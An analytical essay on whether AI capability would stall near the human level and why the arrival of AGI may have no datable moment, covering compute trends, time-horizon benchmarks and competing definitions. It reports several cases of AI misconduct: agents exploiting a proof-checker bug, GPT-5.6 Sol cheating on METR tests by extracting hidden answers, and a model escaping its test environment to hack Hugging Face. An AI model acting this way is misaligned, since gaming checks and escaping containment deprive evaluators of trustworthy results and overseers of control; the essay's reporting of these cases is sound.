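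Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, makes a different argument in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020). Each person can learn only a few fields, and nobody can copy a skill from one head to another, but a single AI could in theory have every skill that any human has. Such a system would be more capable than any human who has ever lived, even if it never beat the best expert in any field. So even if people had already reached the limit in every field, a single mind's overall ability could still rise far above the human level.

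### Advantages that grow with computing power

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence over biological intelligence, and argue that all of them increase as computing power does:

| Advantage | Example | What more computing power adds |
|---|---|---|
| Taking in and producing information | A model reads several books in seconds | It can handle more text, video or sensor readings at once |
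| Speed of thought | A model tries many approaches to a proof | Each step takes less time, or more approaches run in parallel |
| Memory | A model memorises large parts of the internet | It can keep more in mind and retrieve it faster |
| Moving between computers | A program leaves an old machine for a new one | Every better computer is a possible upgrade |
| Exact copying | One trained system becomes a thousand | More copies can run at the same time |
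| Shared experience | What one copy learns is available to the rest | More copies gather more experience |

People also benefit from faster computers, but much less. A solicitor with a better search engine finds the right case sooner but still reads it at the same speed. People can't be copied, so a hospital that needs a second surgeon has to train one from the beginning.

Sharing experience is less straightforward. Identical copies of a model could all learn from what happened to one of them by averaging the changes each would make to its weights, but developers rarely update models continuously while the models are in use. A system that learns only from recordings of another system's actions may also misjudge the effects of its own, because the recordings don't show what different actions would have caused. Hours of film of a careful driver, for example, don't show what would have happened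 if she had braked late.

Some human limits may also be useful. Genewein and colleagues cite an argument by Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, that people developed deep models of the world because they communicate slowly. Someone who can say only a few words per second has to decide what matters and guess what the listener already knows, while a machine that can send everything has less need to do either. If Lawrence is right, relaxing a limit doesn't always make a mind more capable. However, current models seem to have learned many human abstractions from our writing.

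### A thousandfold increase in three years

Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method needs half as many calculations to get the same result, the same computers provide twice as much effective compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three trends of the past decade or longer:

- Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year.
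- Spending on computing hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year.
- Algorithms have become about 3 times as efficient each year.

Multiplying these gives 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to 10 because each estimate is uncertain. Tenfold growth each year for three years gives 1,000 times as much effective compute. They think the trends could continue until at least the end of the decade.

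Spending can't keep growing that fast for long. At 2.5 times a year, $100 billion would become about $950 trillion in ten years, several times the annual output of the world economy. Without spending growth, the other two trends combine to give a 4.5-fold improvement each year (1.5 × 3). Genewein and colleagues cautiously assume that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of 4 each year. A task that costs $1 billion today would then cost just under $1,000 in ten years. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement takes five years instead of three.

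Suppose a company has just enough computing power to run one system that does the work of one person at a person's pace. With 1,000 times as much, it could run 1,000 copies, or perhaps 100 copies at ten times the speed. Working 168 hours a week instead of 40, the 1,000 copies would put in as many hours as 4,200 full-time employees. A company that started with ten systems would have the equivalent of 42,000 employees after the same increase. Genewein and colleagues' definition of ASI requires a system to outperform groups of about that size.

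However, working more hours does not guarantee better results. The groups in that definition consist of experts, whereas an AGI only has to match the median person on most tasks. Forty thousand people chosen at random could do a lot of routine work, but they would probably not design a better jet engine. The copies would have to be experts already, as current models are in some fields, or be able to become experts.

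They would also lose time to coordination. If a fraction *s* of a job has to happen in sequence and N workers share the rest equally, they finish it

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

times as fast as one worker. With 1,000 workers, the job goes 91 times as fast if 1 percent of it can't be divided, and only about 10 times as fast if 10 percent can't. A single system running 1,000 times as fast would avoid this loss, provided it never had to wait for anything else. *Superintelligence 5* illustrates the difference with someone looking for a fact online. A person who worked ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one.

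The formula leaves out the time workers spend talking to one another. A thousand workers form 499,500 possible pairs, which is why large organisations have layers of managers, who lose information as they pass it along. Genewein and colleagues think AI organisations would need fewer layers because an AI chief executive could, almost literally, talk to every employee. According to *Что будет после AGI* ("What comes after AGI"), a Russian report on an essay by Genewein, early experiments show that groups of AI agents do better than single agents on some tasks, but lose more to coordination as they grow. Mistakes can also spread through a group.

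Copies of the same model are also likely to repeat each other's mistakes, whereas two doctors with different training may catch each other's errors. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much nearly identical systems can gain by working together, but they find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would not amount to superintelligence. That seems right for work that people can divide up and check, such as searching for faults in software, but less obvious for work that depends on one good idea.

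### How long machines took to cross the human range

Even without a ceiling, AI could take a long time to get from the level of an ordinary person to that of the best experts. Bostrom expected this to happen quickly. *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Haas, 2015) quotes him as saying that AI would pass from the level of a "village idiot" to beyond the physicist Ed Witten in "a few moments", because the gap between them is tiny on the full scale of intelligence.

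AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has estimated how long AI took to cross the range of human performance on particular tasks. Chess programs reached the level of a human beginner by 1957 and didn't surpass the highest human rating until 2006. (Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but winning one match doesn't establish a higher rating.) There are similar estimates for two other games (Grace, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*; Korzekwa, 2020) and for ImageNet, a test of recognising what is in a photograph (AI Impacts, 2020).

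| Task | Range crossed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft, a real-time strategy game | Beginner to superhuman | About 21 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

The blogger Scott Alexander had found the argument that AI would cross the range of human ability quickly convincing, and thought the data supported it. In *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse*, he says that Grace's broader evidence points the other way. The chess and Go results show that the human range can be wide and that machines needn't cross it in moments.

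Part of the disagreement is about where the human range begins. Trazzi and Yampolskiy say that Go programs went from strong amateur to superhuman in a few months. Grace starts with beginners, so her estimate includes the decades in which programs played worse than a keen hobbyist. Most people who haven't studied Go play badly, but would improve a lot with training. If we measure from what a typical person could achieve after years of study, the range is much narrower.

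The rate at which computing grows matters too. Computing power per dollar grew 1.5 times a year, or about 400 million times over the 49 years that chess took. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, the same increase would take less than nine years. The comparison is rough because chess programmers also found better methods and spent more on hardware, and because general intelligence may need a very different amount of computing from what was needed to cross the range in chess.

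These examples are also a biased sample, because *AI Performance on Human Tasks* began with a question from AI Impacts about skills at which machines had already surpassed people. That question excluded tasks on which machines had stalled below the human level. For some tasks, researchers had tested programs only against experts, so it is hard to tell when the programs passed the average person. Each game also had its own specialised programs, whereas companies now improve one general model at many tasks together. The times in the table are therefore a poor guide to how long AGI would take to become ASI.

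Chess and Go programs are more useful as evidence about ceilings. They reached the level of the best players and kept improving, because nothing in either game made it harder to surpass the world champion than to catch up with him.

### Learning from human data

Language models learn mostly by predicting what people have written, and a perfect imitator of human writers would write only as well as they do. This could cause machines to stall at the human level, and unlike a shortage of chips or money, it would explain why they stalled at that level rather than another.

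Even a model that only imitates people can do a little better than they do. Suppose 101 doctors each diagnose an illness correctly 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A model that learned to give the majority's answer would be right more than 99.99 percent of the time. Real doctors make many of the same mistakes, so the actual gain would be smaller. Human writing also records facts about the world that people had to discover. To predict the result of a chemistry experiment from its method, a model has to represent something about chemistry as well as about how chemists write.

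Training that goes beyond imitating humans makes a larger difference. In May 2017, a version of AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player. By October, its developers had built a new version that learned only by playing against itself, and Grace reports that it won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Genewein and colleagues describe a similar method for language models, in which developers let a model use extra computing power on a problem, keep its best answers, and train the next model on them.

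This works only if someone can tell which answers are best. The rules of Go determine the winner, and a program such as Lean can check a proof. Nothing comparable can check a plan for reforming a school, and a human judge might not recognise a plan that was better than any human's. People can often appreciate work they couldn't have done, as concert audiences do, but they judge it slowly, and probably less reliably the further it is beyond their own ability.

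AI systems can also exploit flaws in automatic checks. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Others copied the trick, though some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Training the next model on the highest-scoring answers would have taught it to exploit the bug.

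Human data is therefore a weak ceiling where results are easy to check, as in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent AI results includes a proof for a version of the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Progress may be much slower in fields where only human judgement can separate good work from excellent work.

### Whether models can form new concepts

Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, has proposed a deeper version of this objection, which the paper calls the "abstraction barrier". Models learn concepts such as force and causality from people, who worked them out by observing and experimenting. The models may be very good at combining these concepts but unable to create new ones.

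Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical model trained on as much text as today's models, but limited to the science known before Newton. They think it highly unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation.

A model given only the knowledge of Newton's time probably couldn't arrive at Einstein's physics, but neither could any person alive then. Physicists took more than two centuries to get from Newton to Einstein, and thousands of people contributed. The model would therefore fall short of science as a whole, which is closer to the standard for superintelligence than to the standard for AGI. Hassabis has suggested a fairer test, which is whether an AI with only the information available to Einstein in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. Few humans would pass this test either, though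 Einstein did. In 2025, Hassabis thought the answer for AI was clearly no.

The evidence since then is hard to interpret. Genewein and colleagues classify AI's achievements so far, including new proofs, as mostly exploring ideas that people had already supplied. A long machine-written proof might well contain a new concept that mathematicians haven't yet recognised, or it might only combine old ones in an unfamiliar way.

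How serious the barrier is depends on its cause. Lerchner argues that computation alone can't discover new concepts without an experiencing agent to connect physical reality to symbols. If so, no amount of computing power would help, and the barrier would be a hard ceiling on one important ability. But this claim about the mind is controversial, and the failures of current models don't establish it. Those failures could equally result from learning mainly from text, in which case systems that learned from cameras, instruments and their own experiments might get past the barrier.

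Even a permanent barrier wouldn't keep all AI at the human level. Genewein and colleagues think it might cap a single system at around AGI while large groups of systems went well beyond that. A million researchers limited to existing concepts would still find a great deal that nobody had noticed.

### Obstacles that slow progress

Most of the remaining obstacles look like they would only delay AI from moving past the human level, rather than keep it near that level however long people tried to improve it.

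Diminishing returns are the clearest example. Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute cuts a model's error rate by a fifth. An error rate of 20 percent would fall to 16 percent after the first increase, 12.8 after the second and 10.2 after the third. The improvements get smaller, but they don't stop at any particular level. The three increases, a thousandfold in total, would take three years at the recent rate of growth, or five if effective compute grew fourfold a year.

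If effective compute stopped growing, this kind of progress would stop too. Current systems are near the human level on many tasks, so a halt in the next few years could leave AI there for a long time. The cause would be a lack of money or better methods rather than anything about human intelligence, and progress would resume if either came back.

Research may also get harder as people make the easier discoveries. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, an increase of about 7 percent a year over forty-odd years. They add that a company could get 18 times as many artificial researchers from little more than a year's growth in effective compute. That comparison is a bit too favourable, because difficulty depends on how much people have already discovered, not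 on how much time has passed. If AI made research ten times faster, it would also use up the easy discoveries ten times faster.

A physicist who commented on *Superintelligence 5* gave an example from his own field. The first experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, were fairly simple and won a Nobel Prize. Within years, a publishable experiment meant stacking graphene and boron nitride in a precise arrangement, wiring it up and destroying the material underneath without spoiling the surfaces. Another commenter said that major discoveries per scientist have declined because the scientific community can't absorb most of what it produces. AI could help with that by reading every paper, but that wouldn't make the graphene experiments easier to carry out.

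The supply of good text is limited too. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of it later this decade. Training carelessly on text that other models wrote can make a model worse. Possible substitutes include simulations, practice on tasks with checkable answers, and data from systems that act in the world. Each substitute needs computing power, so a data shortage could increase the need for chips and electricity. Larger computers also spend more time moving data between chips, which reduces the benefit of adding chips.

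Physical experiments are harder to speed up. To learn whether a drug prevents relapse for five years, researchers have to wait five years, however quickly an AI designed the drug. Better simulations might let them test fewer drugs, but nobody can yet simulate a whole patient accurately enough to replace the trial. Similarly, if AI made chip designers a thousand times faster, they would still have to wait for factories to make the chips.

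Genewein and colleagues stress that even a superintelligence would have limits. No signal can travel faster than light, erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, and no practical computer could search through every possible game of chess. But there is no sign that any of these limits is near the human level. Chess programs, for example, beat every human player even though they can't play perfectly.

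### A ceiling by design

People could also deliberately hold AI near the human level. Game designers already do this when they make computer-controlled enemies miss their first shot, because perfect aim would make the game less fun. Trazzi and Yampolskiy similarly propose restricting an AGI to roughly the ability of an average person or less as a safety measure.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy's proposal shows how artificial a cap at human ability would be. Limiting the machine's processing speed would stop it from thinking faster than a person, but it might still think better. They would therefore also limit its memory, prevent it from upgrading itself or buying computing power online, and perhaps give it some human biases. Regulators would have to restrict the number of copies too, since ten thousand systems with human abilities could do more work than one person. They would also need rules for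 tools. An accountant can use a spreadsheet, so the machine presumably should be allowed one as well, but giving it a million spreadsheets and a program to fill them in would defeat the purpose of the cap.

Limiting a machine to the resources of a human brain wouldn't limit it to human abilities. Trazzi and Yampolskiy estimate that the brain could store up to 10¹⁵ bits, about 125 terabytes, yet they consider it unsafe to give an AGI more than 10 gigabytes, because with more it could store a copy of Wikipedia and recall it exactly. Their limit is less than a ten-thousandth of their upper estimate for the brain. It would also rule out today's large language models, which take up far more space.

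Competition would make such a cap hard to keep. If one firm's system has to spend an afternoon drafting a contract that its rival's system can draft in a minute, the first firm will lose customers or press for a change in the rules. Genewein and colleagues expect similar pressure between countries, because governments that adopt powerful technologies tend to gain influence over those that don't. A limit on only one route to greater ability might also fail. If a government restricted the size of training runs, developers could still run more copies of their systems or improve their algorithms.

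A cap is still possible. Heavy lorries in the European Union carry speed limiters, although their engines could go faster and hauliers would save time. The rule works because it also applies to competitors and inspectors can check it. A limit on AI training could also be checked, because the most capable models need large data centres and advanced chips, which are much easier to find than ordinary software. Genewein and colleagues list tools that governments already use or could adopt, including licences for models above a certain amount of training compute, compulsory tests before release, and temporary bans. They think a large, visible accident could make further scaling politically or legally impossible even if still technically feasible. Research on public opinion has found strong support for regulating AI, even when the question mentions that this could delay its benefits.

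Governments could also agree to stop training more capable models at whatever level AI had reached, and limit how much computing power developers could use, without first defining the human level or settling whether the result was AGI. That is simpler than making a machine imitate an average person, but the limit would need constant attention. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, a training run at the legal limit would achieve as much after three years as one 27 times larger had at the start. To prevent that, regulators would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year.

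## Why there may be no identifiable moment of crossing

If nothing holds AI near the human level, machines will pass it, but there may be no identifiable moment when they do. OpenAI expected such a moment, according to Brockman, and it never came. Any of four mechanisms could hide the date. Machines' abilities reach the human level at different times, the words "general" and "human-level" are vague, people's own abilities change as their tools improve, and tests lose precision close to the crossing. Solving one of these problems may not solve the others. An agreed definition of AGI, for example, would not make an imprecise test more precise.

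### Ten abilities on one steady trend

The tasks that are hard for machines differ from those that are hard for people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that training by trial and error has driven gains in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the results, but is harder to use elsewhere. The resulting mix of abilities can look absurd. In *AI #196*, for example, Zvi Mowshowitz reported the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and also called AIs "remarkably bad" at writing.

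AI abilities differ a lot even within one occupation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that coding agents working without help on the company's own research succeeded at 79 percent of tasks involving monitoring a training run, 35 percent of those involving launching one, and 25 percent of those involving writing the code that serves models to users.

A hypothetical example shows how such a profile affects the date of the crossing. Suppose we score each of a machine's ten abilities as a multiple of the median person's level. The weakest is 4.5 doublings below the median, or about one twenty-third of it, and the others rise in steps of one doubling to 4.5 doublings above it. Every score doubles each year. A top expert is three doublings above the median person, or eight times as good.

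| Year | Abilities at or above the median person | Abilities at or above a top expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 |
| 4.5 | 10 | 7 |
| 6 | 10 | 8 |
| 7.5 | 10 | 10 |

Half the abilities have reached the median person's level by year 0, and all ten have by year 4.5, when seven already match or exceed a top expert. Each ability improves at a constant rate and takes three years to go from the median person's level to the top expert's. The whole set takes twelve years, from year −4.5, when the strongest ability passes the median, to year 7.5, when the last one reaches top-expert level.

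The date of AGI then depends on how we combine the scores. If we average the doublings, the machine reaches human level in year 0. If we average the raw multiples, it reaches human level more than two years earlier, because a few very strong abilities dominate the average. If we require most abilities to be at human level, the date is year 0.5, and if we require all of them, it is year 4.5. Averaging the doublings also puts the machine at top-expert level in year 3, a year and a half before it counts as AGI under the rule that requires every ability.

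The example assumes that the ten abilities cover everything that matters, that they improve independently at one constant rate, that experts are equally far ahead in each, and that human ability doesn't change. Real progress would be less regular. If developers concentrated on the five weak abilities and made them double every six months, all ten would reach human level in year 2.25. If the weakest doubled only every three years, this would take until year 13.5. Abilities held back by the same weakness, as several of GPT-5's were by poor vision, could improve together and produce a more noticeable jump.

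Abilities can also decline from one model to the next. In December 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, judged OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, more intelligent than its predecessors but worse in many of the ways that make a model useful. That is one user's opinion, but it describes a pattern the example rules out.

The most doubtful assumption is that a doubling in task length means the same thing everywhere. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, mostly in software, and related each task's difficulty for AI to the time people need for it. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AI systems. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for them than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If equal increases in task length differ that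 much within software, we shouldn't expect them to match between software and a field like persuasion.

### Grains, heaps and the Bay Area

One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain to something that isn't a heap never seems to turn it into one. But repeating that step implies that ten thousand grains aren't a heap either, which is false. Philosophers call this the sorites problem, after the Greek word for a heap.

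The same reasoning applies to AGI. An ability that doubles every year improves by about 0.2 percent a day, and nobody would say that a 0.2 percent improvement made a machine AGI on Wednesday when it wasn't on Tuesday. Applied to every day in turn, this reasoning implies that no machine can ever become AGI.

Philosophers disagree about where the argument goes wrong. Some, such as Timothy Williamson, think that a heap begins at an exact number of grains, but that we can't know the number. Others think that for borderline piles, "this is a heap" is neither true nor false. On either view, nobody can point to the grain that made the difference. Neither view implies that heaps don't exist, or that a heap is much the same as a grain.

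A vague boundary still has clear cases on each side. A pocket calculator isn't AGI, and a system that beat ten thousand experts at everything would be superintelligent on any sensible definition. We can find the clear cases by checking which verdicts hold wherever we draw the line. In the example, the machine isn't AGI under any of the four rules until shortly before year −2, and it is AGI under all of them from year 4.5. The borderline period between those dates lasts almost seven years.

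Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared the approach to AGI with driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. Someone driving in from Sacramento passes farmland, then towns, then more towns, and there is no particular mile at which she enters the Bay Area. By the time she is in traffic in Oakland, she has certainly arrived. Regional agencies define the Bay Area as nine counties, but on this road the official boundary crosses fields just beyond the town of Davis, where many drivers wouldn't say they had reached the Bay Area.

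People set official thresholds when something depends on them. Microsoft and OpenAI once had a contract under which some of their rights would change when OpenAI achieved AGI. According to the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026), an October 2025 version let OpenAI claim that it had reached AGI but required an independent panel of experts to confirm it, and OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel did. In April 2026 the companies replaced this trigger with fixed dates, which may have little to do with intelligence but are easy for both sides to agree on. The revenue sharing now runs to 2030 and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products to 2032, whatever the models can do by then.

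A vague term makes the moment of arrival hard to identify only if the steps are small. A passenger who flies from New York to San Francisco knows to the minute when she arrived, even though the region's edge is as vague for her as for the driver. If one new model took AI from clearly below AGI to clearly above it, everyone could agree on the date without agreeing on a definition. In the ten-ability example, by contrast, a new model each year would add one doubling, and crossing the borderline region would take about seven models.

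### General at what?

The word "general" is also underspecified. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that the claim "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until we specify the set of tasks, the weight of each task, how to score performance, and the resources the system may use, such as computing power and time.

He proves that the verdict depends on the tasks by taking any system that does better on one task than on another and setting the pass mark between its two scores. The system passes if the easier task carries all the weight and fails if the harder one does.

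Majumdar also shows how changing the weights can change whether a system qualifies as AGI. Suppose a definition requires success on 95 percent of tasks. A system passes every task in the test but would fail one that the testers left out. If they add that task and give it 6 percent of the weight, the success rate falls to 94 percent, and the system no longer qualifies.

He says that "arbitrarily small" changes can do this, but his proof covers only changes larger than the failure rate the definition allows, which is 5 percent here. A system well below that limit would keep its status after smaller changes, but one that already fails 4.9 percent of the tasks would lose it after a shift of about 0.1 percent. The verdict is therefore least stable just after a system passes, when a company would be most eager to announce it.

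He also shows, by adapting a classic theorem about the limits of computation, that no computer program can correctly decide for every possible system whether that system meets a definition of this kind. Testers could still become very confident about one particular system by giving it a large random sample of tasks.

Having to name the tasks is a smaller problem than it sounds. "Tall" also requires a comparison, but once we specify ten-year-olds, whether a child is tall is largely a matter of fact. Genewein and colleagues give AGI a loose comparison of this kind by referring to the median person and most cognitive tasks. People who weight the tasks differently may still agree that a system is AGI if it passes under every weighting they propose. They can't require it to pass under every *possible* weighting, because one of those puts all the weight on the system's worst task, and no human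 could meet that requirement either.

### People with better tools

Majumdar lists access to tools among the things that "human-level" leaves unspecified. For example, whether a machine multiplies faster than the median person depends on whether the person has a calculator. Genewein and colleagues fix the technology available to humans at its 2010 level when they define superintelligence, but they place AGI at the level of "today's humans", a standard that changes as people get new software.

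In the ten-ability example, suppose better tools double what the median person can do every three years. The machine improves at the same rate as before but gains only two-thirds of a doubling a year on people, so its last ability catches up in year 6.75 instead of 4.5.

A person who can consult the machine she is being compared with, and who knows when to trust it, will do at least as well as the machine alone, so it never outperforms her. Genewein and colleagues considered a definition based on this, under which a system is superintelligent once adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to the results. They decided against it, partly because the standard could be far higher, and partly because people might wrongly conclude that humans would have no role left. Even a system that gained nothing from human thinking would need people to direct it towards results they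 found worthwhile.

Chess went through a similar transition. For some years after Deep Blue beat the world champion, a strong player working with a computer could beat a computer alone. A human partner now adds little or nothing, but there is no agreed date for when that changed.

The human baseline can also drop. Huxiu warns that when firms redesign their work around AI and cut staff, people lose the old skills. A machine could then surpass the median unaided person partly because people had become less skilled.

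### Three answers from one test

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how AI compares with people. It records how long people take to complete software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (T/h)^β)

T is the time a person needs to complete the task, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When T equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the model's "50 percent time horizon".

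To find h, the testers need some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains how imprecise the estimate can become when they run short of tasks the model can't do. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks in early 2026, and its estimated h was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee points out that the apparent sudden acceleration could have been a statistical artefact.

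The problem became worse with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
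| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the largest is nearly seven full-time working weeks, but the longest tasks took people about a day.

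If the crossing were defined as a time horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, Sol would fall well short by the standard method and pass easily by the other two. In METR's earlier results, the horizon doubled about every four months. At that rate, the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours is about a year and a half of progress, and the interval from 5 to 40 hours is a year. Even a precise definition would therefore leave the date of the crossing uncertain by a year or more.

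Smaller choices about how to analyse the results also affect the estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the results became more sensitive to these choices as fewer tasks remained that models could not do. One statistical correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent and changed those for older models less.

The human baseline is also uncertain. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, and that its tasks are unrealistic because a computer can mark them, nobody else is involved, and mistakes have minor consequences. If the people in the sample took twice as long as typical professionals would, every horizon is twice as long as it should be. The growth rate would be unaffected, but any crossing would appear to happen one doubling time too early. The lack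 of realism is a more serious problem, because models may improve at different rates on messy work.

There is some evidence that the date of a crossing would depend on which tasks are used to measure it. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter time horizons than the benchmarks do, and slower growth. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. The task length at which they succeed half the time is therefore perhaps two or three hours, compared with 11.3 hours on METR's most cautious figure for an earlier model. The two sets of tasks differ, so neither figure refutes the other.

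In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's updated tests. Newsroom America reports that these include much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks are closer to real research, but they have no answer key, so the results depend on the judges.

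### A rising index without a step

Combining many tests also reduces the noise, as the research institute Epoch AI does in its Capabilities Index. Because models have taken overlapping sets of tests, statisticians can put them all on one scale, much as an exam board can compare candidates who sat different papers. In Epoch's figures, the best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The score rose faster in the later years, at around 15 points a year, but no single release stands out as the change from one kind of machine to another.

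People have nevertheless announced AGI at several points: Agüera y Arcas and Norvig in 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen in 2025 with OpenAI's o3, and Huang with Astra. We can't tell from the index which of them was right, because a combined score doesn't show which tasks a model does better than people. Its smoothness also doesn't prove that every ability improved smoothly, since a jump in one ability may not be visible in an average.

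A similar index from the firm Artificial Analysis has newer scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead in November 2026 with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The two indexes use different scales, so this score can't be added to Epoch's series.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth gives another reason not to trust the impression of being at a turning point. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, he says that from any point on an exponential curve, the curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind. If a quantity doubles every year, next year's increase always equals the current total. This is as true in year 3 as in year 30, so we can't use the feeling that everything is about to change to work out where we are on the curve.

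### "AGI is not a milestone"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025), arguing that AGI would not be a turning point even if we could identify it. They wrote the essay after the release of o3 led some commentators to say that AGI was here.

They begin with the atomic bomb, which they think has misled people about AGI. The Manhattan Project had a real milestone because the explosion was unmistakable and the bomb affected the war immediately. They don't expect the arrival of AGI to be observable or to have immediate consequences.

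They see three kinds of definition, each with a serious fault. The first defines AGI by its effects, as OpenAI's charter does when it refers to economically valuable work, but those effects depend on the world as well as the machine. For example, an AI can't do the whole job of a medical researcher unless we let it experiment on people, which we shouldn't do. The second defines AGI by a machine's inner workings, such as whether it truly understands, which are very hard to test. The third relies on benchmarks, which encourages companies to build systems that pass them but may be of little use elsewhere.

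Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a much improved o3 to show how little we would learn from calling a system AGI. This model would play superhuman chess by downloading and running a chess program. It might meet several definitions of AGI and still fail at many ordinary jobs, and it couldn't learn new skills from experience without retraining.

They argue that the effects would not be immediate, because people adopt technology slowly. Electricity and computers took decades to spread because firms had to develop products, retrain staff and reorganise work, and governments had to write new rules. As AI makes some tasks cheap, people will move to others, so "humans are a moving target", they write in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter's later name. Even in the long run, the slowest sectors would hold back growth. They say steam power alone would not have given the Roman Empire an industrial revolution.

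They apply the same reasoning to rivalry between countries. Knowledge of how to build models spreads quickly, so a lead of a few months matters less than how well a country uses the technology.

In discussing catastrophic risk, they distinguish a system's capability from the power people give it by letting it order materials, direct staff or act on the internet. People can decide to keep a system under supervision however capable it is.

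Finally, they doubt that AGI would lead quickly to superintelligence. AI already does a good deal of AI research, but collecting data, paying for computing and getting researchers to pursue unpopular ideas would still slow that research down. They concede that they could be wrong and want early warning systems for AI that rapidly improves itself. But they think definitions of AGI don't capture this danger, since a system could be AGI without rapidly improving itself, and vice versa. They conclude that an announcement of AGI shouldn't change what any business or government does, and that we can only judge in retrospect whether a system was AGI.

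When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay, Microsoft had very good reason to care about an announcement of AGI, because its contract with OpenAI depended on one. The companies' decision to remove that trigger supports the essay's advice, though it also shows that a vague threshold can matter if people attach consequences to it.

The claim about slow adoption is weakest where AI developers use their own products. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices, 62 percent more than in September. This didn't require any other industry to reorganise. Spending isn't the same as useful output, but quick adoption in AI research would matter most for later AI progress.

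A recent incident also tested their distinction between capability and power. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody had chosen to give it that power. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, blamed incompetence, telling Live Science that the companies hadn't isolated the system properly. If he is right, people could have kept control, as Narayanan and Kapoor say. But their argument is less reassuring when skilled people with strong reasons to keep control fail to do so.

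### Gradual and still fast

Change can be fast even without a visible threshold. In the ten-ability example, every ability becomes about a thousand times stronger in ten years without any sudden jump. If a student begins a three-year degree when the machine matches the median person in her subject, it will match the top experts by the time she graduates. This will affect her career, even though she may never be able to say in which week the machine overtook her.

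Someone can therefore accept Narayanan and Kapoor's view about recognising AGI but reject their view about its effects. Genewein and colleagues take roughly this position. They think a series of transformative changes across science and technology may be more likely than a single transformative step.

Disputed definitions and overlapping confidence intervals support the view that nobody will be able to date the crossing, but they don't show how quickly hospitals or armies will adopt the technology. If change is both gradual and fast, waiting for an unmistakable sign could be a serious mistake, because the sign may never come.

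### Abilities with a finish line

Some individual abilities have fairly sharp thresholds. A proof checker either accepts a proof of the Riemann hypothesis or rejects it, and a successful proof would be announced on a specific date. Computer attacks can also have a clear end. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take an expert 20 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute found GPT-5.5 could complete it.

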